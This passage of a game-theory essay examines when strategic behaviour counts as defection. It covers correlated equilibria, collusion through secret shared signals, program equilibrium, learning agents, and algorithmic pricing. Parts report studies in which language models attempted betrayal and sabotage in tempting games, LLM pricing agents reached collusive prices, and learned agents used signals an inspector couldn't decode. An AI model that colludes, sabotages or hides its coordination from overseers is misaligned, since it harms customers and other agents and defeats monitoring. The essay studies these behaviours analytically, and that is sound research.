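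Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger acknowledged this inconsistency and didn't consider it a fault. They argued that if people can bind themselves in advance, the modeller should include that option in the game tree. Battigalli and Manzoni (2026), in *Reciprocity and Dynamic Consistency*, agree that such changes of heart may be psychologically realistic, but deny that reciprocity requires them. In their model, which is still preliminary, Player 1 responds to how kind they believe Player 2's original plan was, and revises that belief only after learning something new about the plan. If Player 1 was already certain that Player 2 would give 4 with probability 3/4, a single bad result leaves Player 2's kindness at +1, and Player 1 has no wish to retaliate.

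The better rule may depend on what the probability means. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prefer to read it as a fraction of a population, in which three quarters of people always give 4 and the rest always give 0. Somebody who gets 0 has then met an ungenerous person and has good reason to think less of that person. But if one person decides by rolling dice, and the other player knows the odds, the other player learns nothing about that person's intentions from a bad roll.

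## Correlated choices: coordination, communication and coalitions

The one-shot model's assumption that players choose independently rules out a coin that several of them can see. Formally, the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the players' separate probabilities:

P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = p₁(a₁) × p₂(a₂) × … × pₙ(aₙ).

If two players each choose A or B independently, P(A, A) × P(B, B) must equal P(A, B) × P(B, A). Two players who randomise but always match break this condition, because P(A, B) and P(B, A) are then zero while P(A, A) and P(B, B) are not.

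### A signal that prevents crashes

In 1974, Robert Aumann worked out what self-interested players can do without this assumption. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or dare.

| | Driver 2 yields | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver dares and the other yields. In a third, each driver independently dares with probability 1/3, so they crash one time in nine. Each driver's expected payoff is then the same for yielding, (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 2 = 14/3, or about 4.67, as for daring, (2/3) × 7 = 14/3.

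Suppose a referee draws one of three equally likely cards, "both yield", "only Driver 1 dares" or "only Driver 2 dares", and tells each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring gives 7 and yielding gives 6. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding gives an average of 4 and daring gives 3.5. Neither can gain by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, and they never crash.

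| Outcome | Independent choices | Referee's cards |
|---|---|---|
| **Both yield** | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| **Only Driver 1 dares** | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| **Only Driver 2 dares** | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| **Both dare** | 1/9 | 0 |

Each driver dares a third of the time in both columns, so someone who watched only one driver couldn't tell whether there was a referee.

The instructions have to be private. If both drivers saw the card "both yield", each would dare. A public coin toss to decide who dares also prevents crashes, but it gives each driver an average payoff of 4.5, less than they get by choosing independently.

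Daring against a driver who yields is a formal defection from mutual yielding if both payoffs count equally, because the daring driver's payoff rises from 6 to 7 while the total falls from 12 to 9. But a driver who dares on the referee's instruction is following a plan that benefits both drivers on average, while one who dares after being told to yield risks the crash that the plan was meant to prevent. The payoff table doesn't include the instruction, so it can't distinguish these cases.

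A shared history can correlate players' choices without a referee. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that if players make well-calibrated forecasts from past play and choose their best responses to those forecasts, the overall pattern of their choices approaches a correlated equilibrium.

### A shared coin that hurts a third player

The drivers' signal helps everyone in the game, but a signal can also help some players at another's expense. Suppose two raiders each go to the north or south gate of a town, and a guard picks one gate to watch. The raid succeeds only if both raiders go to the same gate and the guard is at the other. The raiders get 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

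If the raiders choose independently, going north with probabilities p and q, the raid succeeds with probability pq when the guard is in the south and (1 − p)(1 − q) when the guard is in the north. The product of these two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one can't be more than 1/4. The raiders can guarantee a 1/4 chance of success by each tossing a coin. If they both use the same coin toss, they always arrive together, and the raid succeeds half the time wherever the guard goes.

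Each raider still goes to each gate half the time, so no test of one raider's behaviour alone can detect the coordination. Comparing their records would expose it quickly, since independent raiders would make matching choices in ten consecutive raids only once in 1,024 times. But the match wouldn't prove an agreement, because both might have followed the same weather forecast.

Formal defection considers one player's change of action at a time. When the two raiders and the guard each toss a separate coin, neither raider can gain by switching alone, so there is no formal defection. Yet if the raiders switch together to a shared coin, the guard's chance of stopping the raid falls from 3/4 to 1/2. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Nash equilibrium, which ignores changes that teammates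 make together.

American makers of electrical switchgear used this kind of scheme in the 1950s to rig sealed bids. A rota that became known as the "phases of the moon" told each firm when to bid low. Each firm won some contracts and lost others, as an honest bidder would. (Firms that keep prices high only because each fears retaliation don't need a rota.)

Shared signals can also make punishment harsher in repeated games by lowering a player's minimax payoff, which is the floor on equilibrium payoffs in the folk theorem. If the guard gets 1 for stopping a raid, the guard's minimax payoff is 3/4 when the raiders randomise separately and 1/2 when they use a shared coin flip.

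### Team-maxmin equilibrium

In 1997, Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium, a solution for teams without a shared signal. The teammates have the same payoffs, and each makes a separate random draw. They choose probabilities that together maximise the team's expected payoff against the opponent's most damaging reply. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), the definition allows for an opponent who knows how the team plays. For the raiders, the team-maxmin equilibrium is to toss separate coins.

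No Nash equilibrium is better for the team than this one, but some are much worse. If both raiders always go north and the guard always waits there, every raid fails. Neither raider can fix this alone, because a raider who went south would arrive without the other.

In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) measure what a team loses when its members randomise separately, as the ratio of its guaranteed payoff with a shared signal to its guaranteed payoff without one. In their worst case, the team wins only if every teammate chooses the same option as the opponent. With two options, this is the raid example with one gate relabelled. With ten options and four teammates, a shared signal guarantees a 1 in 10 chance of winning, compared with 1 in 10,000 for separate draws.

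In general, this ratio can reach mⁿ⁻², where m is the number of options per player and n is the number of players including the opponent, and it can't be higher if payoffs are never negative. To prove this limit, Basilico and colleagues turn any coordinated plan into a separate plan for each teammate. One teammate keeps the frequencies from the original plan, and each of the others chooses with equal probability among the options the plan gave them. The team then keeps at least 1/mⁿ⁻² of its guaranteed payoff.

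In most games, though, the loss is far smaller. The researchers generated 100 games with random payoffs for each combination of number of players and number of options, and the average ratio in large three-player games was about 1.15. This is an overestimate, because they could only approximate the best separate strategies. The exception was a family of games about price competition, where a shared signal seemed to matter more as the number of possible prices grew.

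The random games probably understate the danger from deliberate collusion. Random payoffs seldom reward exact matching, and people who want to collude can look for situations that do.

### What teammates can say, and who can overhear

In a game tree, teammates may also learn things during play that they want to share. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compares teams that can communicate before and during play, only before play, or not at all. One example adds a spy who sees the opponent's move and can only report it.

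Suppose the raiders have a lookout who sees which gate the guard has chosen.

| When the team can communicate | Chance that the raid succeeds |
|---|---|
| **Before and during the raid** | 1 |
| **Only before the raid** | 1/2 |
| **Never** | 1/4 |

With a radio, the lookout raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1. But the lookout has only one action, so a test that compares a player's action with the alternatives cannot be applied. A modeller has to include messages among the actions to count the lookout's contribution as hostile.

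Celli and Gatti also measured the value of communication during play in random three-player game trees. On average, communicating throughout was less than twice as good for the team as communicating only beforehand, although in the worst possible case for trees with 2,048 end points it is more than 45 times as good. The gaps grew as players saw less of each other's moves, and Celli and Gatti suggest the gaps may be largest in one-shot games. If everyone sees every move, all three kinds of team do equally well.

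The value of a shared signal also depends on keeping it secret from the opponent. A guard who can see the raiders' coin will be waiting for them, and the most the raiders can then guarantee is 1/4 again. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) explicitly assumes this secrecy. One of its examples is a group of charities, police, park staff and volunteers trying to catch illegal loggers in Madagascar, so the team with the secret plan may well be the one protecting something.

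Teammates who share a secret coin flip can communicate privately through a public message. In a game from Carminati and colleagues, the first teammate sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and publicly announces a bit. The second teammate and the opponent each guess the original bit, and the team wins if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. Without a shared coin, the message helps the opponent as much as the teammate, and the team can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning. With a shared coin, the teammates can agree that heads means the announcement is true and tails means it is false. The second teammate always guesses correctly and the opponent learns nothing, so the team wins half the time.

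Half of these announcements are false, but they mislead nobody, because the second teammate knows which ones to reverse and an opponent who understands the game ignores them all. Counting false statements would therefore make the first teammate look like a liar, although the advantage comes from the secret code.

Carminati and colleagues analyse such teams by treating each as a single player with imperfect memory. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for a player with perfect memory, drawing a complete plan at random beforehand is equivalent to randomising separately at each decision. But the raiders are like one player who chooses a gate for the first raider and forgets that choice before choosing for the second. Randomising separately at each choice then gives 1/4, whereas drawing one plan for both raiders gives 1/2.

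Players can coordinate well with a simple agreement. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, studied two players colluding against a third in small versions of poker and other standard games. They found that a few joint plans were often enough to achieve the best possible result, even though only one teammate randomised within each plan. Colluders could memorise such a short list and leave no written evidence.

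Learning programs can also coordinate in this way if they have something to coordinate on. Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies*, point out that programs with separate policies can't do better than the independent result in a game like the raid. The researchers gave each team a random signal at the start of every game, and the teammates learned to attach a meaning to it that an inspector couldn't discover from the signal alone.

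### Programs that read each other

Players can also link their choices without a coin or a message if each can see how the other makes decisions. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. An equilibrium in the choice of programs is called a program equilibrium.

One useful program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. With three programs to choose from, the payoffs are:

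| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Cooperate only with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate only with a copy** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the copy-checking program, each gets 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Having players submit programs changes the game but not the theory of rational choice. The programs' actions are linked, but the players still choose their programs simultaneously and independently, and the usual definition of equilibrium applies.

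The copy-checking program also defects against any program that isn't an exact copy of itself. It exploits a program that always cooperates, and it defects even against one that works the same way but has a comma in a different place. A group of players who all used it would form a coalition against everyone else, even if they had never met.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program in 2019. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, because each chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, and the others copy it. With the payoffs used here, no opponent can gain by defecting if ε is at most 1/3, which is also the limit on forgiveness in the repeated dilemma.

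Like the folk theorem, program equilibrium allows too many outcomes as equilibria. Player 1's program could impose the same lopsided deal as in the repeated game, where Player 1 defects half the time, Player 2 always cooperates, and the penalty for refusing is mutual defection.

### Near-identical players

Two agents that run the same program on the same information will make the same choice, even if neither can read the other. Suppose two players in the dilemma know that their choices match with probability r, whichever choice each makes. The expected payoff is 3r for cooperating and 5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r for defecting. A player who treats their own choice as evidence about the other's will therefore cooperate if r is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent).

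The standard objection is that a player can use the correlation to predict the other player's choice but can't affect it, because they both choose at the same time. Defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The economist Ken Binmore calls the opposite view the fallacy of the twins.

Both sides of this dispute can accept the same payoffs and probabilities, so their disagreement is about the theory of rational choice. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it, while causal decision theory evaluates it by what it causes. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma between two similar players is a version of Newcomb's problem, the best-known case where the two theories disagree. He sided with causal decision theory, so he thought both players should defect.

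The objection is convincing for most pairs of people, whose choices are only loosely linked. Douglas Hofstadter argued that sufficiently rational players should cooperate because they would all reason alike. In 1983, he put a 20-player version of the prisoner's dilemma to friends and colleagues, and 14 of them defected.

The objection is weaker for exact copies, because it relies on comparing outcomes that can't occur, such as one copy defecting while the other cooperates. Even under causal decision theory, a designer who knew that the program would play against itself should make it cooperate. But the designer's choice adds an earlier move to the game, and it doesn't settle what a copy should do once it is playing.

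The formal definition of defection is implicitly causal, because it holds the other player's strategy fixed. If both copies are cooperating and one switches to defecting, the switch therefore counts as a gain of 2 at the other's expense. But if both copies must switch together, each one's payoff drops from 3 to 1, so neither gains and the switch is not defection.

### Players who give themselves away

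People's faces and voices may reveal what they are about to do, even though people are not copies of each other. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2018) calls players opaque if a change of plan by one has no effect on the others, and translucent if the others might notice. Game models usually assume opaque players. Suppose cooperating costs c and gives the other player a benefit b. A player who intends to cooperate thinks that the other will cooperate with probability β, and that if the first player switches to defecting, the other will notice with probability α and defect too.

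Sticking to the plan gives βb − c on average and switching gives (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

αβb ≥ c.

With a benefit ten times the cost, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect has reason to cooperate if they expect at least a 20 per cent chance of detection. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same player needs to expect at least a 75 per cent chance, and even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate needs to expect at least 50 per cent.

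Capraro and Halpern keep the payoff table but change the definition of a best response, so that a player's beliefs about what the other will do can depend on whether the player switches strategies. If people give themselves away in time for others to react, a modeller could get the same result by changing the game instead. The game tree would include a chance that the second player sees the switch before moving. The standard objection would then no longer apply, because the choices wouldn't be simultaneous.

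The objection does apply to anonymous experiments over computers, where participants cannot see signs of guilt in each other's faces. Capraro and Halpern accept that a belief in translucency is arguably out of place there, and suggest that people carry it over from everyday life.

Capraro and Halpern's model fits several experimental findings. As it predicts, cooperation rises with the number of players in games about contributing to a public good and falls in games about price competition. The model also explains why people defect more when they already know the other player's choice, since detection no longer matters once that player has chosen. They cite an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which about 90 per cent defected when they knew the other player's choice and 63 per cent when they didn't.

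But a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts the same effects of group size. Capraro and Halpern also did not directly measure how translucent people believe they are. The two explanations have different implications for hostility, because somebody who cares about the other player should cooperate even when defection would probably go unnoticed, whereas somebody who cooperates only for fear of being noticed may defect once a face-to-face conversation moves online.

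## Judging whole policies: the definition restated and tested on learning agents

Someone who cooperates out of concern can make the same moves as someone who cooperates for fear of being noticed. An analyst has to work out what each person's strategy would lead to from that point on to tell whether it is adversarial.

### Comparing what follows a betrayal

Alex Turner wrote his definition of formal defection, in *What counts as defection?*, for games in normal form. One can apply the same two conditions to a game that goes on for some time. Start from a history h, and write Vᵢ(s | h) for the discounted payoff that player i can expect from that point on if everyone follows the profile s. Switching to a strategy σ is then a defection at h if it meets both conditions:

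1. Personal gain: Vᵢ(σ, s₋ᵢ | h) > Vᵢ(s | h)
2. Social loss: Σ wⱼVⱼ(σ, s₋ᵢ | h) < Σ wⱼVⱼ(s | h)

This version is an illustration, not a published standard. It still holds the other players' strategies fixed, but their actions can change because a strategy includes responses to what others do.

Suppose two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have cooperated so far, and each plans to answer any defection by defecting forever. With a discount factor of 0.8, continuing to cooperate is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 to each. If Player 1 betrays Player 2 and then keeps defecting, Player 1 gets 5 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 9 and Player 2 gets 0 + 4 = 4. The betrayal lowers Player 2's payoff by 11, but it also lowers Player 1's by 6, so it isn't a formal defection.

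With a discount factor of 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 to each player, while the betrayal gives Player 1 about 5.4 and Player 2 about 0.4. Player 1 gains and the total falls, so the betrayal now counts as defection. It counts only when the discount factor is low, even though it does far more damage when the factor is high.

Neither result shows what Player 1 was trying to do. At a discount factor of 0.8, a Player 1 who thought Player 2 would never retaliate expected a payoff of 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25, and tried to exploit Player 2 but failed. A Player 1 who knew Player 2 would retaliate accepted a loss of 6 to make Player 2 lose 11, which looks more like spite. Harm, profit and intention therefore need separate tests. Harm depends on the victim's payoff, profit on the actor's, and intention on what the actor believed at the time.

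The restated test catches some plans that look harmless one move at a time when it is applied to whole strategies. The table lists each player's payoff first without the switch and then with it.

| Switch | Actor | Other player | Defection, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Betraying a permanent retaliator, δ = 0.8** | 15 → 9 | 15 → 4 | No |
| **Betraying a permanent retaliator, δ = 0.3** | 4.3 → 5.4 | 4.3 → 0.4 | Yes |
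| **Making the investment that deters an entrant** | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 0 | Yes |
| **Extorting a partner who always cooperates (average per round)** | 3 → 3.73 | 3 → 1.91 | Yes |
| **Forgiving a defection when both use tit-for-tat, δ = 0.8** | 13.9 → 15 | 11.1 → 15 | No |

The investment looked like a waste of money when the entrant's decision stayed fixed. Here the entrant's strategy stays fixed instead, which is to enter unless it sees the investment. The extortioner cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds, but the test compares whole policies by what they yield.

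A baseline that covers every history can also separate an attack from the response to it. Suppose the baseline is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect permanently. If Player 1 defects first, that departs from the baseline, while Player 2's later defections follow it. This distinction is only as fair as the baseline, which in a repeated game can itself be a pattern of exploitation.

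### Cooperation and defection as sets of policies

A program that learns by trial and error usually chooses among simple actions such as stepping forward, turning or firing, and whether it cooperates or defects depends on how it combines hundreds of them. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. Researchers still use their model, the sequential social dilemma.

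The model starts with a Markov game, in which each agent sees part of the world's state and acts, and the agents' actions together influence the next state and everyone's rewards. The researcher picks a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and sets two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold form the cooperative set, and those that score above the upper one form the defecting set.

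The researcher then pairs policies from the two sets, lets each pair play, and averages the rewards. The results fill a two-by-two table like that of the prisoner's dilemma, except that each row stands for a whole policy. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and the players have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both.

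Leibo and colleagues tried this on two simple video games. Each agent used a neural network to estimate how much reward each action would bring, and treated the other agent as part of its environment.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out. They measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce or absences were long, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or absences were short.

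When the researchers filled in the payoff tables for Gathering, most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed is the more obvious motive for aggression here, but fear is also one. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, each wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers varied the radius and the bonus for hunting together, and counted a lone capture as the uncooperative outcome. Larger bonuses and wider radii led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. They either met first and then hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other. The payoff tables included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games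 of chicken.

An analyst who had only a prisoner's dilemma table from each game would expect similar behaviour in the two games. The researchers then changed the agents instead of the games.

| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| **More weight on future rewards** | More defection | More defection |
| **More stored experience to learn from** | Less defection | Less defection |
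| **Larger neural network** | More defection | Less defection |

The effect of network size depends on which behaviour is harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, so in Gathering more capable agents were more aggressive. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. The payoffs don't reflect how hard a policy is to learn, so no adjustment to them would reveal this difference.

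The effect of patience is more surprising, because in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, an agent that fires gets extra apples only after its rival is gone, so patience makes firing more attractive. The agents also didn't reason about how their own behaviour would change what the other learned, so the risk of teaching a rival to fire didn't deter them.

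### Trouble with the threshold

Suppose three policies fire in 2, 10 and 30 per cent of steps. With thresholds of 5 and 20 per cent, the first is cooperative, the third is defecting, and the second is neither. If the researcher raises the lower threshold to 15 per cent, the second policy is classified as cooperative even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Leibo and colleagues accepted that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree and that some policies may be neither cooperative nor defecting.

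They built their payoff tables for Gathering using cooperators trained in environments with plentiful apples and short absences, and defectors trained in environments with scarce apples and long absences. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a game contains a dilemma, but a poor way to judge a particular agent, because its label would depend on where it had trained.

Counting shots also leaves out why an agent fired, so returning fire counts as much as shooting first. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses a game called Cleanup, in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Firing the penalty beam takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, and the beam is meant for punishing agents who eat apples without cleaning. Applying the Gathering measure to Cleanup would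 label the agents who punish as defectors and the free riders as cooperators.

Turner suggested replacing the count with his own definition. The analyst would choose a profile in which nobody fires and ask which policies are formal defections from it. An agent that fired at a loss to itself would then no longer qualify. Turner acknowledged that the analyst would still have a free choice, now of the profile instead of the threshold.

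Even a label based on outcomes can reflect how difficult a task is. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built eight versions of the stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. Agents earned 25 points each for catching the stag together and 2 for foraging, and an agent that met the stag alone lost 1. The versions differed only in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random.

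In five versions the agents learned to hunt together at least some of the time. In the other three they almost always foraged, and earned about 4 points between them when they could have had 50. The stag moved at random in all three. Foraging counts as defection in the standard table, but these agents may have been unable to learn to corner an unpredictable animal together.

### Unequal agents

Most of these experiments use identical agents, so if one earns less, a researcher may suspect that the other exploited it. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, studied agents that earn different amounts for the same behaviour. They call a dilemma asymmetric if any of the four payoffs R, S, T and P differs between agents.

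One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays a silent partner, he serves five years and the partner three. Someone comparing only the sentences would mistake the betrayer for the victim.

The researchers also used Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples that grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby. Cooperating means leaving apples alone where few remain. Taking the last apples counts as defection, and so does firing at an agent that isn't defecting. This rule is better than counting shots because it depends on what the target has been doing.

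Five of the agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. Under a training method that penalises unequal rewards, both groups fired about equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were aiming at the high earners, because removing one narrows the gap in rewards. Under another such method, the low earners stopped moving altogether.

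The attacks stopped when the researchers compared each agent's earnings with its own best and worst results so far instead of with the others' raw totals. In the two-prisoner example, the same adjustment gives the betrayer a score of 1 and the silent partner a score of 0. A rule intended to make the low earners fair had rewarded them for attacking agents that may have done nothing wrong, so an account of that hostility has to include the people who wrote the rule.

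### Tempting language models to betray

Researchers can also define the behaviour in words and have a judge look for it. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) presents a system that alters text-based games, or invents new ones, to give a language model an opportunity to show a chosen behaviour. The paper defines betrayal as abandoning or violating an established cooperative arrangement, commitment or expectation when that is strategically advantageous, and sabotage as deliberately reducing another agent's ability to achieve its objective.

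Under these definitions, betrayal requires a prior understanding and an advantage, while sabotage requires harm and intention but no advantage. Player 1's betrayal, which earned a payoff of 9 instead of 15, would therefore not meet this definition of betrayal, but it could count as sabotage if Player 1 meant to ruin Player 2's chances.

Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played each game three times with instructions to win. The researchers compared the altered version with the original game where a suitable one existed.

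| Behaviour | Episodes with an attempt | Change from the original game, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 79.6% | +14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| **Betrayal** | 49.7% | +9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
| **Sabotage** | 43.1% | +16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |

The comparison gives some evidence that the alterations led to more sabotage, but it included only ten sabotage games. It included eight betrayal games, and the interval for those is too wide to tell whether the alterations also led to more betrayal. The attempt rates come from situations designed to be tempting, so they don't show how often these models would betray somebody in ordinary use. The rates also depend on the models' instructions. When the researchers told the models to explore the game for useful strategies, attempts at betrayal rose by 12.9 percentage points and attempts at sabotage by 11.6.

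A language model did most of the judging, supplemented by automatic checks of the game records. On the games adapted from existing ones, the model agreed with a human reviewer in 49 of 57 cases, about as often as two humans agreed (17 of 20). The reviewers often found it unclear how a scenario separated the target behaviour from normal play.

Some models also misunderstood the rules. In one game, a model mistook the number of players in a berth for a payoff, wrongly concluded that an ally had defected, and so tried to recruit new partners. A judge who knew only the moves would probably have misread them.

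### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing programs raise the same problem in real markets, where the victims are customers who aren't players in the sellers' game. Interest in what economists call algorithmic collusion dates from around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026).

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Such programs learn by trial and error how much each action is worth, and these settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) describes this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, and stresses that nobody had written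 the scheme into the programs or told them to communicate.

Judging each move separately makes such a market easy to misread. The retaliatory price cut is the only move that benefits buyers immediately, but the prospect of it keeps prices high the rest of the time.

Sara Fish and colleagues studied pricing agents built on language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). The agents reached high prices without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Fish and colleagues call this autonomous algorithmic collusion, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains as high prices that arise without anybody designing the programs to collude. The term describes an outcome, so it doesn't identify a wrongful act.

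Evidence from real markets also doesn't settle what causes the high prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports research on German petrol stations. Where two firms shared a local market, margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the interaction between the programs raised prices. But the same review cites a study in which prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology.

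*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the assumption, held by many economists, that collusion needs a threat to keep sellers from undercutting each other. It describes an equilibrium with prices near the monopoly level in which one seller learns from experience and the other follows a policy that can't contain a threat, because it doesn't depend on its rival's prices.

A small example shows how this can work. A buyer will pay up to €10 and buys from the cheaper of two sellers, who have no costs and charge whole euros, with a minimum of €1. If the sellers chose prices once, competition would push the price down to €1 or €2. Now suppose that Seller A tosses a coin every day and charges €10 or €5, whatever Seller B does. Seller B tries different prices and keeps the one that earns most:

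- At €9, B sells on half the days and averages €4.50.
- At €4, B sells every day and earns €4.
- No other price earns B more than €4.

B therefore charges €9. A sells on the days it charges €5 and earns €2.50 a day on average, while the buyer pays €7 on average. Both sellers earn more than they would from competing, and neither has threatened or punished anyone.

Hartline (2026) replies in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that such an outcome is uncompetitive but isn't collusion. Collusion requires at least two parties who could reasonably have acted otherwise, and B has done only what any competent seller would do. Hartline defines competitive prices as those that result from an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so that game is the baseline for judging prices even though it can't describe how the sellers behave.

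*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) turns the same idea into a test of each seller separately. A seller passes if, for each price it charged, no other price would have earned more on average against the demand it faced when it charged that price. B passes, but A fails because it could have earned €8 every day by charging €8 while B charged €9. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that prices can't stay above the competitive level if all sellers pass.

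Hartline seems right about B, but the case against A is less clear. He points out that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a seller who is manipulating the market from one who is bad at setting prices, and concludes that regulation has to cover both. The formal definition of defection doesn't settle the case against A either, because in this example a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the sellers. The total stays at €10 and, with equal weights, nobody has defected. If high prices also stopped some people from buying, there would be a social loss.

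Other research gives different explanations for high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that simple programs can keep prices high because they estimate demand with a faulty model, which looks more like carelessness than conspiracy. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) attributes high prices among Q-learning programs to the settings their designers choose, so on this account that choice is the act to investigate. If each designer chose the settings best for their own firm, profits would be only slightly above the competitive level.

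The law mostly applies a different test. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that current legal theory focuses on explicit agreements, so sellers who reach the same high prices in other ways may be acting legally.

### What an analyst has to state

The betrayal at a discount factor of 0.8 shows how much a verdict depends on choices that the word "adversarial" doesn't settle.

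| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Mutual cooperation: Player 2 loses 11 | Permanent mutual defection: Player 2 loses 1 |
| **Horizon** | One round: Player 1 gains 2 | All later rounds: Player 1 loses 6 |
| **Others' responses** | Player 2 keeps cooperating: Player 1 gains 10 | Player 2 retaliates forever: Player 1 loses 6 |
| **Information** | Player 1 expected no retaliation: failed exploitation | Player 1 expected retaliation: possibly spite |

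The analyst must also state whether the verdict applies to a move, a policy or a coalition. A single shot in Gathering might be self-defence even if the policy behind it is to shoot at every opportunity. In the raid on the town, neither raider gains by switching alone, but the pair gains by coordinating through a shared coin flip.

Others' responses are the easiest of these to overlook, because developers often test a program against a world that doesn't react. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that most AI is developed this way, and that people, institutions and other programs adapt once a system is in use. They imagine rival booking systems that reserve extra restaurant tables to guarantee seats for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and diners are shut out of "fully booked" restaurants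 with empty tables. Each program does its own job well, so developers who tested any one of them against restaurants that never change their behaviour would find nothing wrong.

A one-shot model is enough when the players meet once, can't see or influence each other's choices, and have no shared signal. It can also be enough in a longer relationship if no later event could change the verdict. A player who betrays a cooperator and then keeps defecting gets at least 5 + δ/(1 − δ), because the other player can't push their payoff below 1 in any later round. This is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating whenever δ is below 0.5. The betrayal also lowers the combined payoff from 6 to 5 in the first round, and later rounds can't make up the loss because none can add up to more than 6. So if the baseline is mutual cooperation and both players count equally, an analyst who knows that δ is below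 0.5 needs only the two-by-two table to call this betrayal a formal defection, without knowing how the victim would respond.
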